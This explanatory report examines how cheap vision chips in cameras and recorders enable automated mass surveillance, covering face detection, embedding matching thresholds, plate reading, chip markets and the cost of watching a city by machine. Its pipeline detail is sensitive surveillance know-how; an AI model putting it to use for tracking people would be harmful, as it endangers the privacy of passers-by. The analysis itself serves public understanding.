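# Cheap Embedded Vision Chips and the Spread of Automated Mass Surveillance

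## What is a vision chip, and what counts as mass surveillance?

A vision chip is a small computer on a single piece of silicon, installed inside a camera or in a box beside it. It turns the raw signal from an image sensor into watchable video, compresses that video, and runs neural networks that pick out people, faces, vehicles and number plates. The industry calls it a "vision AI SoC" (system-on-chip). Camera makers pay about $2.50 per chip on average. The largest supplier in 2024, by number of chips shipped, was SigmaStar, a chip design company in Xiamen, China, founded in 2017.

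Mass surveillance by cameras, in its most important sense, means collecting identifying records on everyone who passes, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Many cameras with vision chips don't do this. A police camera on a lamp post above a pedestrian crossing helps to show the difference.

### The parts of the chip

Light enters the lamp-post camera through a lens and falls on an image sensor, both of which are outside the vision chip. The sensor's output is noisy, its colours are off, and a face in the shade of a bus shelter may be nearly black. The first block on the chip, the image signal processor (ISP), reduces the noise, corrects the colour and balances glare against shadow. Every later step depends on this one, because a neural network cannot recover a face from an image with too little detail.

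The video encoder then compresses the stream into a standard format such as H.265 so that it can be sent over a network cable and stored on a hard disk. One minute of video at the low resolution of 640 by 480 contains about half a billion pixels, according to Jay Stanley's *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019), a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

The neural processing unit (NPU) makes this an AI chip. A neural network consists mostly of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and an NPU does many of them at once, using much less power than a general processor would. Makers quote its peak speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, and SigmaStar's flagship camera chip reaches 3.2. Engineers train the network elsewhere and load the finished model onto the camera. The camera only runs the model, which is called inference.

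An ordinary processor (CPU) runs the operating system, manages the network connection, and responds when the NPU detects something, for example by sending an alert. Memory holds the video frames being processed and the neural network's weights, which are the numbers produced by training. Memory is often the main constraint in a cheap camera, so engineers commonly store the weights as whole numbers of 4, 8 or 16 bits to save space, which can reduce accuracy.

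### Camera, recorder or server

The lamp-post camera can analyse its own video, but its owner may prefer to do the work somewhere else.

Edge inference is analysis done on the camera or on a box near it. According to *A Survey on Video Analytics in Cloud-Edge-Terminal Collaborative Systems* (2025), running the analysis on the device itself gives quick results, uses little bandwidth and keeps sensitive video where it was recorded. Instead of a continuous video stream, such a camera can send a line of metadata, a structured record such as a time, a place and "adult, red coat, heading north". The survey also notes that edge devices have little computing power and a small power budget, both of which limit how complex a model they can run.

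A network video recorder (NVR), which stores the streams of several cameras, also contains a vision chip, usually a stronger one than the cameras have. SigmaStar's flagship recorder chip has an NPU of 8 TOPS and can handle 32 channels of high-definition video. Some vendors sell the analysis as a separate "AI box". Hanwha Vision's AIB-800, according to SEN.news' *Hanwha Vision AI Box AIB-800*, adds AI functions to as many as eight cameras that the owner already has. Intel's *Build Scalable Edge AI Video Surveillance Solutions for Smart Cities* describes a unit for a road junction or transit station that connects directly to up to 24 cameras and analyses their video on site. These recorders and boxes complicate any plan to limit surveillance through the chips in cameras, because they can analyse video from an old camera that has no NPU.

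Central servers, in a police data centre or a commercial cloud, have far more capacity than a camera. Edge servers usually have less capacity than cloud servers (*Edge-Based Video Analytics*, 2023), so the most demanding models tend to run centrally. A central server can also compare footage from many cameras and is better suited to holding a large database of faces. But the video has to be sent there, so many systems split the job, with the camera finding the face and the server identifying it.

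It is fair to say that edge inference protects the privacy of a family with a doorbell camera, since the video never leaves the house. With the police camera, it may do nearly the opposite. The raw video stays on the lamp post, but the record that matters, who crossed and when, is small enough to send easily to headquarters.

### Four things a street camera can do

The oldest is recording. The camera compresses and stores the video, and unless something happens at the crossing, nobody looks at it before the disk overwrites it.

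In detection, the next step up, the NPU marks a region of the image and labels it, for example as "person" or "bicycle", without identifying the person. This is enough to count pedestrians or to hold a green light for someone crossing slowly. The European Commission's worked examples for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, include thermal cameras that spot trespassers on railway tracks. The Commission does not class these cameras as high-risk, because their purpose is to detect that someone is present, not to identify them.

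Verification is a one-to-one comparison in which a system checks a person's claimed identity, as when a phone compares its holder's face with its owner's. The lamp-post camera has no use for verification because pedestrians at a crossing do not claim an identity, but a staff entrance across the road might use it.

Identification is one-to-many: the system searches a database for a match to one face. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) distinguishes this from one-to-one matching by describing two kinds of test that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs on face recognition software. The first compares an input face with one known face, and the second compares it with a whole database. To make database searches fast, the software reduces each face to an embedding, a short list of numbers, and compares the lists.

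Under European law, the lamp-post camera with identification switched on is a remote biometric identification system. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page covers systems that identify people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance and by comparison with a reference database. It separates real-time systems, which produce the match without significant delay, from "post-remote" ones, which search footage afterwards. Footage from a camera that only records can therefore still be used to identify people. Police can run last week's video from the crossing through a face search today, provided the disk still holds it.

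### Where mass surveillance begins

Definitions of mass surveillance differ on whether collecting data is enough or whether the data must also be analysed. Privacy International's *Mass surveillance* counts any system that collects, analyses or generates data on large numbers of people without limiting itself to those under reasonable suspicion. Read literally, this covers a corner shop's video tape as well as a city-wide face search. *Mass Surveillance*, from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, requires systematic monitoring, collection *and* analysis of personal data, by states or private bodies. The second definition fits cameras better, because a tape that nobody analyses exposes very little about the people on it.

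On that view, verification is not mass surveillance, because the person takes part and the system checks one claim. Detection alone is not either, since counting pedestrians identifies none of them. One-to-many identification of everyone who crosses is the clear case of mass surveillance.

Two harder cases fall between these. Suppose the lamp-post camera searches only for twenty wanted people on a watchlist, the stored set of people or vehicles that a system looks for. To find them, the system must scan the face of everyone who passes. Defenders of such systems can reasonably answer that no record of the others is kept if the software discards each non-match at once. That protection depends on a retention setting that passers-by cannot inspect and that an administrator can change in a minute without touching the camera.

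The other hard case involves no faces. A number plate identifies a car's registered keeper, so a camera that logs every plate builds identifying records without biometrics. Clothing is weaker evidence of identity but still useful for following someone. One of the Commission's examples is police software that tracks a fleeing suspect from camera to camera by clothing colour and body outline. The Commission places it outside the Act's high-risk category for remote identification because it extracts no biometric features. That may be legally correct, but if the system keeps such descriptions of everyone, an officer can trace one person's movements across a city for a day and learn their name from a single building they enter.

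### Why automation matters

Cameras covered streets and shops for decades before cheap vision chips, with only a modest effect on ordinary people. Stanley argues that this is because most stored video is never watched. Collecting video became cheap while watching it stayed expensive, so people on camera remained "practically obscure", a phrase Stanley takes from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision. Stanley cites an industry estimate of about 40 million cameras in the United States. Watching them all live, with one person per screen in eight-hour shifts, would take 120 million people.

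Those people would also do the job poorly. A 1999 guide to school security from the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs describes experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, about twenty years earlier, in which people watched monitors for hours, looking for particular events. After 20 minutes, most people's attention had fallen well below acceptable levels. The guide concluded that live monitoring was a poor use of school staff and that cameras were useful mainly for the recordings they provided after an incident. In *AI Has Made Video Surveillance Automated and Terrifying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier observes that computers do not get distracted or tired and do not have to be paid.

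These systems make mistakes, and vendors have often oversold them. But even a mediocre one changes things for a person at a crossing, because it processes every frame, whereas a guard might have glanced at one in a million.

In the 1980s, a shop camera fed a video recorder in the back room, and a business that wanted live monitoring hired a guard. Software later took over some of the watching, at first largely on servers. It improved sharply with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large sets of labelled examples and, according to Stanley, had its breakthrough in about 2012. Smaller models and cheap NPUs then let cameras do the analysis themselves. About one vision chip in seven shipped with an AI accelerator in 2020, and about four in ten did in 2024. By March 2025, most commercial surveillance cameras had some form of analytics built in, according to Stanley (2025)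 in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*. The newest systems use vision language models, which let users search video using everyday sentences and often run on large companies' servers. Stanley expects more of these models to run locally, and SigmaStar's latest camera chips already support transformers, the type of network behind them.

### One chip for the doorbell, the vacuum cleaner and the police

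A video doorbell detects parcels, a robot vacuum cleaner detects chair legs, and a police camera detects faces. All three need a cheap, cool-running chip that cleans up an image, runs a trained neural network on it and passes the result to a processor that acts on it. They differ mostly in the model that engineers load and the system that receives the output over the network, neither of which the chip determines.

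Makers sell separate part numbers for separate markets, with different connectors and memory, but the specifications don't clearly separate harmless chips from dangerous ones. SigmaStar's chip for household robots runs at 1.5 TOPS and also compresses 4K video, much as a security camera must. Its chip for in-car video recorders, at 4 TOPS, is faster than its flagship chip for surveillance cameras. A government that restricted chips above a certain NPU speed could therefore restrict the dashcam chip but not the surveillance chip.

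Export officials call goods with both civilian and military or security uses "dual-use". Vision chips are dual-use commodities, unlike the more typical specialised item, such as a machine tool, which has a few identifiable buyers. SigmaStar sells mostly standard parts, mainly through distributors, so a maker in its position may never learn where a given chip ends up. The research behind the models is just as hard to separate into civilian and surveillance work. Stanley argues that work on robots and self-driving cars spills over into surveillance, since software that can steer a machine among people can also interpret much of what a street camera records.

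### Do cheap chips drive the spread, or only accompany it?

The argument that cheap vision chips drive mass surveillance starts with footage that nobody watches. If the cost of human attention kept people obscure, then a chip that costs a few dollars and can substitute for that attention removes the main obstacle, and surveillance should grow wherever cameras are already installed.

The opposing argument is that many millions of homes have doorbells with much the same chip, and these don't create police files. To identify people from detected faces and act on the matches, a government also needs a database of faces, servers to search it, staff, and the will to do it. It could also run the analysis on recorders and servers, with no AI in the cameras.

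The two accounts predict different things. If cheap chips drive automated surveillance, it should spread as prices fall to places that could not previously afford the guards, whatever their politics. If chips only accompany it, cities with near-identical cameras should differ widely in how closely they track their residents, depending on budgets, databases and political decisions. Both accounts could be partly true if politics determines whether a government watches its population and chip prices limit how many street corners it can cover.

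## How does a camera turn video into records of people?

A woman in a red coat takes eight seconds to cross the road under a lamp-post camera. By then, a well-equipped system can have a dated, searchable record of her face, her clothes and the direction she took. The cheap chip's share of this work depends on the stage at which the camera passes its data to larger computers.

Suppose the camera contains a Hi3516CV610, made by HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company. HiSilicon's Chinese-language product brief, *Hi3516CV610 超高清智慧视觉 SoC* (2024), describes a chip for indoor and outdoor security cameras. Its neural processing unit (NPU) can perform up to one trillion operations a second (1 TOPS) and has hardware support for transformers. Two small Arm processor cores run the camera's software, and the video encoder handles 4K at 20 frames a second. The chip typically draws about one watt and measures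 9 millimetres on each side.

### Finding her in the picture

When the sun is behind a person, their face can be a dark patch in a single exposure. The chip's image signal processor can merge two frames with different exposures to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. It also corrects lens distortion and reduces haze. HiSilicon advertises clearer faces and number plates in low light. The weakest version of the chip cannot merge exposures and has half the NPU speed.

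Next the chip makes a small copy of the frame for the NPU, which runs a detector, a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a label, such as "person", and a confidence between 0 and 1. YOLOv8n, a widely used compact detector, takes images 640 pixels square. A 4K frame is 3,840 pixels wide, so the copy has a sixth of the width. A face that was 60 pixels across shrinks to 10, which leaves very little detail, but the person's whole body is still about 110 pixels tall. Engineers therefore often have the chip find the person first, then cut the head and shoulders out of the full-size frame and run a smaller network on that piece to find the face.

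The second search takes little computing power. In benchmarks published by the hardware company Seeed, a compact face detector called RetinaFace processes 145 images a second on Rockchip's low-end RV1109 chip. Rockchip is a Chinese designer whose camera chips compete with HiSilicon's. Camera makers don't need their own AI engineers for any of this, because HiSilicon supplies ready-made detectors for faces, human figures, vehicles, parcels and pets.

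### What fits in 1 TOPS

YOLOv8n needs about 4.35 billion multiply-accumulate steps per frame, according to Bamberg, Minnella and colleagues (2025), in *eIQ Neutron*. By convention, each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one frame costs about 8.7 billion operations. At 15 frames a second the sum is:

8.7 billion × 15 ≈ 130 billion operations per second = 0.13 TOPS

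At its advertised speed, the Hi3516CV610's NPU could run seven such detectors at once, each using 13% of its capacity. In practice it may have room for only one, because NPUs can run far below their advertised speeds. Bamberg and colleagues compared the advertised and delivered speeds of two commercial NPUs on two standard networks. A 4 TOPS unit delivered 0.73 and 0.82 TOPS, and an 11 TOPS unit delivered 0.89 and 0.26. Rockchip's RV1126, a 2 TOPS camera chip, runs YOLOv8n at about 35 frames a second in the Seeed figures, which works out at 15% of its peak speed. If the HiSilicon chip were equally efficient, it would run the detector at about 18 frames a second, so running it at 15 would take up most of the NPU.

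The loss comes mainly from moving data. An NPU has a small, fast memory next to its multipliers, and slower main memory holds everything else. The NPU that Bamberg and colleagues designed has 1 MB of fast memory, while YOLOv8n has 3.2 million weights as well as large intermediate results, so the chip has to fetch the network in pieces while the multipliers idle. Good scheduling helps a great deal. The same team's 2 TOPS design ran YOLOv8n in 24.6 milliseconds, compared with 98.2 milliseconds for a rival with the same peak speed and memory. The exact ratio is uncertain because most of the team works for NXP, which sells the faster design, and the rival's figure is an estimate from its vendor's own software.

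Even the number of operations per frame is a poor guide to a detector's speed. YOLO11n, a newer detector, needs 6.5 billion, according to *YOLO26 vs YOLO11*, a comparison by Ultralytics, which developed both models. That is a quarter fewer than YOLOv8n needs, but on the RV1109 YOLO11n runs at 11.7 frames a second and YOLOv8n at 24.

Accelerators that plug into a computer are also limited by the speed of the cable or bus. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) tested this by increasing the size of a network's output from about 4 kilobytes to 4 megabytes while keeping the computation time fixed at 2.7 milliseconds. Each extra megabyte added about 2.5 milliseconds, so at the largest size the transfer took more than three times as long as the computation.

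The chip can also run out of memory space. The main version of the Hi3516CV610 has 128 MB (1 gigabit) of built-in memory, which the operating system, the video encoder and every neural network must share. One uncompressed 4K frame takes about 12 MB, so ten of them would nearly fill it. The weakest version has only 64 MB.

### Squeezing a network into 8 bits

Engineers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers. Quantisation replaces each of them with a shorter one, most often a whole number between −128 and 127, which takes 8 bits. A group of numbers shares one scale:

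original number ≈ scale × whole number

If the weights in a group run from −0.5 to 0.5, the scale is 0.5 ÷ 127, or about 0.0039. A weight of 0.2 becomes 51, which stands for 0.2008. The weights then need a quarter of the memory, so the chip spends less time fetching them. Multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers are also smaller and use less power. Two of Rockchip's cheapest camera chips, the RV1103 and RV1106, accept only 8-bit models, according to Ultralytics' conversion software.

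*CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) shows both the benefit of converting a detector to 8-bit numbers and a common problem with doing so. The project measures cucumbers with a camera and a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Converting the whole detector shrank it from 41.7 to 11.1 MB and made it 2.4 times faster, but it stopped finding cucumbers. The network's last layer used one scale for both box positions, which run from 0 to 640, and confidence scores, which run from 0 to 1. Covering the positions required steps of 7.71, so every score rounded to zero. Keeping the last layer in 32-bit numbers fixed the problem but cut the speed gain to 1.4 times.

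Face recognition networks stay accurate when engineers compress them carefully. In *Ef-QuantFace* (2024), a medium-sized 8-bit network correctly matched 96.4% of same-person photo pairs on a standard test, at a setting that wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people. An 8-bit network with nearly twice as many weights did about as well.

### One track and one good picture

At 15 frames a second, the woman appears in about 120 frames. A tracker links her boxes across frames, typically by predicting where each box will move and choosing the new box that overlaps the prediction most. Without a tracker, the system would recognise her in every frame and, if she were on a watchlist, send an alarm each time. *Edge-GPU Based Face Tracking for Face Detection and Recognition Acceleration* (2025) reports that placing a tracker between detection and recognition reduced processing time and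 power use without changing accuracy. Tracking takes little computation, and the Hi3516CV610 has a separate block for it and for motion detection, which leaves the NPU free to run the neural networks.

Most of the 120 pictures are poor because she looks down at her phone, and then a cyclist passes in front of her. The system grades the face in each picture and keeps the best. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025) describes one method, which locates landmarks such as the eyes and mouth and passes their positions to a small classifier trained on video frames hand-labelled as good or bad. On footage of about 600 people from real surveillance scenes, filtering out the bad frames made later face comparison more reliable.

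The camera industry follows much the same order. *AI Products Introduction*, a set of training slides from about 2020 by the large Chinese camera maker Hikvision, covers detection, then tracking, grading, capture and finally comparison.

### From a face to a match

The software rotates and scales the best picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth corners fall on standard positions in an image 112 pixels square. A second kind of network turns that image into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Sustainable Face Recognition on Low-Power Devices with VQ-VAE Embeddings* (2026) describes MobileFaceNet, a compact network that produces 128 numbers. Larger networks commonly produce 512. The individual numbers do not correspond to features such as nose width or eye colour. Training pushes embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people apart.

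Compact face-recognition networks can run inside a camera. *FaceLiVT* (2025) reports that MobileFaceNet has under a million weights, so at 8 bits each they fit in less than a megabyte. *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) reports that it needs about 440 million operations per face, compared with 8 billion for the larger ResNet34. But on an identification benchmark in the same paper, MobileFaceNet ranked the right person first 42% of the time, compared with 56% for ResNet34, which gives a buyer a reason to send face images to a more powerful computer.

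To compare two embeddings, x from the street and y from the watchlist, most systems calculate their cosine similarity:

S = (x · y) / (|x| |y|), with a match if S > t

Here x · y means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, |x| is the length of x (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), and t is a threshold the operator chooses. S is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

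In a simplified example, each embedding has only three numbers. The woman's is (2, 1, 2). Person A on the watchlist has (1, 2, 2), and Person B has (2, −2, 1). All three have length 3. For A, the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so S is 8/9, or 0.89. For B, they add up to 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so S is 4/9, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.64 the system reports only A, and with a threshold of 0.35 it reports both.

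Systems use very different match thresholds. *City Sentinel* (2026), a research design for city surveillance, uses 0.35, and *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which looks for missing people in crowds, uses 0.72. Biometric Update reported that London's police flagged scores above 0.64 in 2024. Each network spreads its scores differently, so these figures don't show which system is strictest. Within one system, though, lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also stops more innocent ones.

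Comparing a face with a watchlist takes little memory or computation. An embedding of 512 numbers takes about 2 kilobytes, so a watchlist of 1,000 people takes 2 MB, and checking one face against all of them takes about a million operations. A chip like the Hi3516CV610 has enough memory and computing power for this, but camera makers often reserve the feature for higher-end models. In the Hikvision slides, the 3 Series cameras only capture faces, while the 7 and 8 Series also compare them. An Australian retailer, Security Wholesalers, listed two 7 Series cameras at A$950 and A$1,309, though these prices also cover motorised lenses and the brand.

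### Number plates

When a car stops for the woman, the camera locates the vehicle and its plate, then crops and straightens the image of the plate. A small network reads the characters. One such network, LPRNet, takes an image of only 24 by 94 pixels, and even the RV1109 can read about 30 plates a second with it, according to Seeed's figures. Plates are easier to match than faces because the system can look up the text exactly, without a similarity score, though some systems allow for a misread character.

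Some designs merge the detector and the reader. *A Unified Framework for License Plate Identification and Character-Recognition* (2026) describes one 8-bit network that does both in 6.8 milliseconds per image, compared with 48.3 for two separate networks. The merged network ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, an Nvidia board much more powerful than the Hi3516CV610, and used 315 MB of memory and 9.4 watts. The Hi3516CV610 could not hold it, so cheap cameras have to use the smaller networks. Plate cameras that Hikvision launched in 2020 also record a vehicle's make, colour and direction, which helps when a driver has covered or swapped the plate.

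### What the camera leaves to other machines

The camera can now send on a record containing the time, its own location, a track number, a description such as "red coat, heading north", the best face picture and perhaps the embedding. If 10,000 people use the crossing in a day, their embeddings take up about 20 MB. A day of 4-megapixel video takes up about 5 GB in HiSilicon's most compact format, 250 times as much. Some Hikvision cameras can send just the face pictures when the network is poor.

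The recorder usually compares the faces with stored pictures. Hikvision's *DS-7604NXI-K1 (B) 4-ch 1U K Series AcuSense 4K NVR*, a datasheet from a Moldovan public tender, describes a small four-camera recorder that stores up to 20,000 face pictures, enough for everyone in a small town. The recorder can find faces in video from only one camera, but it can compare faces from two if the cameras capture the faces themselves.

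Larger recorders show the same pattern. The table gives the number of cameras from which each of several models in the Hikvision slides could process faces at once.

| Hikvision recorder | Stored face pictures | Ordinary cameras | Cameras that capture faces themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| iDS-7600 series | 100,000 | 4 | 8 |
| iDS-7700 series | 100,000 | 8 | 16 |
| iDS-96064 | 500,000 | 12 | 24 |
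| iDS-96128 | 500,000 | 24 | 48 |

The chip in the camera doubles what each recorder can do, so a city with thousands of cameras needs fewer recorders, but these recorders can recognise faces without it. The doubling is partly because a recorder must decompress video before analysing it, and it can skip that step when the camera sends ready-made pictures of faces. HiSilicon's *Hi3536AV100 解码AI处理器* (2021) describes a chip for 64-camera recorders that can decompress full-HD video from only 16 cameras at a time.

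London's police have used a separate system, rather than the cameras themselves, to recognise faces. Cameras on a van, lamp post or street sign send video to this system, which scans the faces and compares them with a watchlist, according to a Metropolitan Police leaflet. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who trigger no alert. *Police use of facial recognition*, a UK government guide, also describes this deletion.

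Servers search databases of millions of faces, partly because the databases don't fit in a camera's memory. ROC (2025), an American face recognition company, said that its software searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds in a NIST test. A million embeddings of 512 numbers take 2 GB, sixteen times the built-in memory of the Hi3516CV610. Comparing one face with a million others takes only about a billion operations, far fewer than YOLOv8n needs to process a single frame. To search inside the cameras, a police force would also have to copy its population database to every lamp post, update every copy and accept the risk that someone could steal a camera with the data in it.

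Servers also link sightings. In the Hikvision slides, an operator uploads a face picture and gets back every similar capture with its time and place, which the server can plot as a route on a map. A feature called "personal archive" opens a file for everyone the cameras see. The software groups similar faces, so a stranger is listed as "Pedestrian A" with a set of times and cameras, and the file can include a real name once a match provides one. Another function raises an alarm when someone appears unusually often, which requires a record of everyone who passes but no watchlist. Hikvision suggests that police use this alarm to find potential criminals.

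The system attaches a name to the woman's face by comparing it with an identity register, or by following her route to a turnstile that reads her travel card. Hikvision sells separate servers for storing large volumes of data and says the cloud level of its system combines many kinds of data.

### Searching video by description

The newest hardware lets an operator type "person walking a dog" and see matching clips. Most such searches compare embeddings, as face recognition does. Engineers train an image network and a text network together on captioned pictures until a picture and a sentence that describes it produce similar embeddings. The system embeds each picture once, when the camera captures it, and stores the result. To search, it embeds the typed sentence and finds the pictures with the closest embeddings. In the 2026 interview *Ambarella executives on new chips for agentic AI workloads*,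 a marketing executive at the US camera chip company Ambarella describes this kind of search as matching against metadata written at capture, with no need to analyse the old footage again.

In Seeed's figures, Rockchip's low-end RK3566 and RK3562 chips embed only 2 to 3 images a second with CLIP, a well-known embedding model. With one good picture per person, 2 images a second is enough for about 7,000 people an hour. Rockchip's older camera chips, the RV1109 and RV1126, don't support CLIP.

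In June, Hikvision (2025) announced a video recorder with this feature, the AcuSeek NVR. It accepts searches such as "white van" and "person wearing a hat and black clothing", and Hikvision promised results in seconds. In September, Hikvision (2025) added the same search to its central management software and its Hik-Connect 6 platform. The company's cameras that run large models have had a narrower use so far, with Hikvision (2025) marketing its DeepinViewX cameras mainly for longer detection range and fewer false alarms at perimeters.

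A vision language model, which can answer questions about an image or describe it in sentences, needs much more computation. Seeed reports that on two Rockchip chips, Qwen3-VL-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, took 1.6 to 2.1 seconds to process one small image and then wrote 10 to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. A short description of the woman would take roughly five seconds, so a model like this can process selected images but not every frame of live video.

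Memory is again the tighter limit. A model with 2 billion weights takes 1 GB even at 4 bits per weight. HiSilicon advertises a built-in multimodal model for the Hi3516CV610 without stating its size, but a chip with 128 MB can hold only a far smaller model. Forlinx's *Edge AI at Scale* says that Rockchip's RV1126B, a 3 TOPS camera chip, runs 2-billion-weight models smoothly. Forlinx sells boards with that chip, and a board running such a model would need much more memory than a basic camera has.

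Ambarella (2026) says its CV7 chip, announced in January 2026, has more than 2.5 times the AI performance of its predecessor, the CV5, and can process four 4K streams while running a vision language model. XPU.pub's *Ambarella CV7 Applies Edge AI to Multiple 8K Video Streams* puts the gain over Ambarella's mid-range CV72 at only about a third. The intended buyers include makers of multi-lens enterprise cameras. In *Ambarella CV72S Targets Security*, a 2023 analysis, Joshi called high-end security cameras a small-volume segment and expected Ambarella to have to compete with low-cost Asian suppliers further down the market.

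Qualcomm, the US maker of phone chips, wants to sell camera chips at every price. It bought the camera chip company Augentix in 2025 and offers chips for devices from home doorbells to police body cameras. But in *From hardware to intelligence*, Qualcomm promises support for language models only on "select platforms".

For now, cameras at the $2.50 end of the market detect people and capture faces, while the models that can describe a scene run on expensive cameras, recorders or servers. Even the expensive hardware still uses older types of network for tasks that need precision. The Ambarella executive says in *Ambarella's N1 SoCs* that conventional networks remain the most accurate for reading number plates and matching faces, and that vision language models are better for open-ended questions.

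The same article describes Ambarella's N1 family of chips for recorders and AI boxes. One version handles 12 full-HD streams on about 20 watts, and a larger one analyses video from up to 32 cameras on about 50 watts. Qualcomm also offers boxes that add natural-language search to existing cameras.

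## What does it cost to watch people by machine?

In 2024 SigmaStar sold 53.0 million AI security-camera chips for $133.4 million, or $2.52 each. The next four suppliers charged between $2.52 and $2.65. Recorder chips do more work and cost a little more, with SigmaStar's averaging $3.40.

These five companies supplied nine in ten of the AI chips that went into security cameras that year. The published ranking describes SigmaStar's rivals without naming them, but the descriptions of third to fifth place fit Novatek of Taiwan and two Chinese firms, Rockchip and Allwinner. At these prices the world market is small. Camera makers spent about $314 million on AI chips for security cameras in 2024, which is less than Ambarella earns in a year.

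The AI itself costs less than $2.52, because a camera needs a chip anyway. SigmaStar also sells plainer security chips without an NPU. Subtracting the AI chips from the company's total security sales for 2024 leaves about 46 million other chips, at roughly $1.60 each. A camera maker that chose the AI version paid about a dollar more, and part of that dollar probably bought better image processing. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures may classify products differently.

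### Dearer and cheaper chips

Ambarella's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives an average price of about $15 for the company's chips, six times SigmaStar's. That average covers everything Ambarella makes, including chips for cars, and its new CV7 sells for much more. Ambarella has shipped about 45 million AI chips in total, fewer than SigmaStar sold for security cameras in 2024.

Axera, a Chinese designer whose chips go mainly into network and coaxial cameras, sells cheaper chips than SigmaStar. It still ranks first in the middle and upper part of the market, with 24.1% of shipments, according to a consultancy's ranking cited by Finet, a Hong Kong financial news outlet. In 2024 Axera sold 49.9 million vision chips for RMB 360 million, or about $1 each, according to 国投证券（香港）'s *爱芯元智 IPO 点评* (2026), a broker's note on the company's stock market listing. The average price across all its camera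 products, including simple auxiliary chips, was about 76 cents in 2025, based on the revenue and shipments in Axera's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026).

Investors are paying for part of that low price. Axera spent RMB 596 million on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue of RMB 562 million. But SigmaStar made a net profit of RMB 308 million that year on revenue of RMB 2.97 billion, so a chip maker can sell at around $2.50 and still make money.

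Chip prices are no longer falling much. The average price of SigmaStar's security chips fell from RMB 17.0 in 2023 to 15.5 in 2024, then rose to 15.9 in 2025. Axera more than doubled the number of camera chips it sold in the first half of 2026, and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that prices also rose as costs increased further along the supply chain. Revenue from these chips grew by 169.5%, so their average price can't have risen by more than about 35%. Some of that rise came from customers moving to better chips.

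SigmaStar commissioned the study behind the market figures and needed a flattering one for its own listing. The study's ranking of suppliers omits HiSilicon, which US export controls had pushed out of much of the market. It also omits Axera, whose 49.9 million chips would have put it second for security cameras. Many of Axera's chips probably fall outside the study's definition of an AI chip, but the gap is large enough to make the market shares less reliable than the prices.

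### From 13 million chips to 128 million

Camera makers bought 13.2 million AI chips for security cameras in 2020 and 127.9 million in 2024. Shipments of network cameras grew far more slowly, from 185.2 million to 289.6 million. Most of the increase therefore came from makers replacing a plain chip with an AI chip in cameras they would have sold anyway. If every AI chip went into a network camera, the share of new network cameras with one rose from 7% to 44%.

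AI cameras seem to have spread more because AI became a standard feature at a small extra cost, much as cameras did in phones, than because prices collapsed. Chip prices rose in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted supply, yet shipments of AI camera chips grew by 76% in 2021.

Of the network cameras shipped in 2024, 158.0 million were consumer models, the kind people put on a front door or above a cot. Their owners want to know about parcels and burglars, but these purchases help pay for chip designs that police departments also use. Shipment totals are therefore a poor measure of state surveillance, since chip shipments could rise tenfold without a government tracking any more people.

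### Ten thousand cameras, three ways

Suppose a city of one million people has 10,000 street cameras, or ten for every thousand residents. That is about the average in Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, according to a study that SigmaStar commissioned. The figure for the US and UK is about 100. To identify the people who pass each camera, the city can use human watchers, central servers or the chips in the cameras. Several inputs below are round, plausible assumptions, which readers can change to redo the calculation.

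If one operator watches 20 screens, the city needs 500 posts. Staffing a post day and night takes 168 hours a week, and a full-time worker covers about 34 of them after holidays and sickness, so each post needs five people and the whole system needs 2,500. The 4.38 million hours of watching a year would cost about $44 million at an assumed $10 an hour, or about $9 million at $2 an hour in a poor country.

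Even this staffing would provide little effective surveillance. As the Sandia experiments showed, people cannot watch a monitor attentively for long, and twenty screens at once are harder than one. The operators would also produce no records. If 5,000 people passed each camera in a day, and a clerk needed 30 seconds to note the time, the place and a description of each, writing up one day for all the cameras would take 417,000 hours, or 52,000 clerks working eight-hour shifts.

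**Central servers.** If each camera sends video at 4 megabits a second, the city's network has to carry 40 gigabits a second, or 432 terabytes a day. Storing thirty days of video takes 13 petabytes, which costs about $390,000 at an assumed $30 a terabyte for bare disks. HiSilicon's most compact compression format would cut the daily total to about 50 terabytes.

The analysis could run on Ambarella's larger N1 chip, which handles up to 32 cameras on about 50 watts. The city would need 313 of these chips, drawing less than 16 kilowatts in total. We don't have a price for a finished box, so we assume $1,000 to $5,000. That gives a one-time cost of $0.3 million to $1.6 million, or $31 to $157 per camera. A data-centre graphics processor would handle more video streams and cost more, but the range is wide enough to allow for that.

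The city could also send still frames to a commercial AI model. Stanley cites a December 2024 calculation by the technologist Simon Willison that a Google Gemini model could analyse 68,000 personal photos for $1.68. At that rate, analysing one frame every ten seconds from each camera would cost the city $780,000 a year, or $78 a camera. Stanley estimates that the United States has 40 million cameras. Analysing their footage the same way would cost about $3.1 billion a year, for a job that would otherwise take 120 million human watchers. The woman in the red coat crosses the road in eight seconds, though, so the system would miss her about one time in five. Analysing a frame every second would catch her, at ten times the price. Prices for AI models of a given ability have been falling by something like tenfold a year, so these figures are already too high.

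Putting a $2.50 chip in each of the city's 10,000 cameras costs $25,000. Since the cameras need chips anyway, the extra cost of AI is closer to $10,000. Each camera sends 5,000 records a day, each with a 50-kilobyte picture and a 2-kilobyte embedding. The whole city produces 2.6 terabytes of records a day, 166 times less data than the video.

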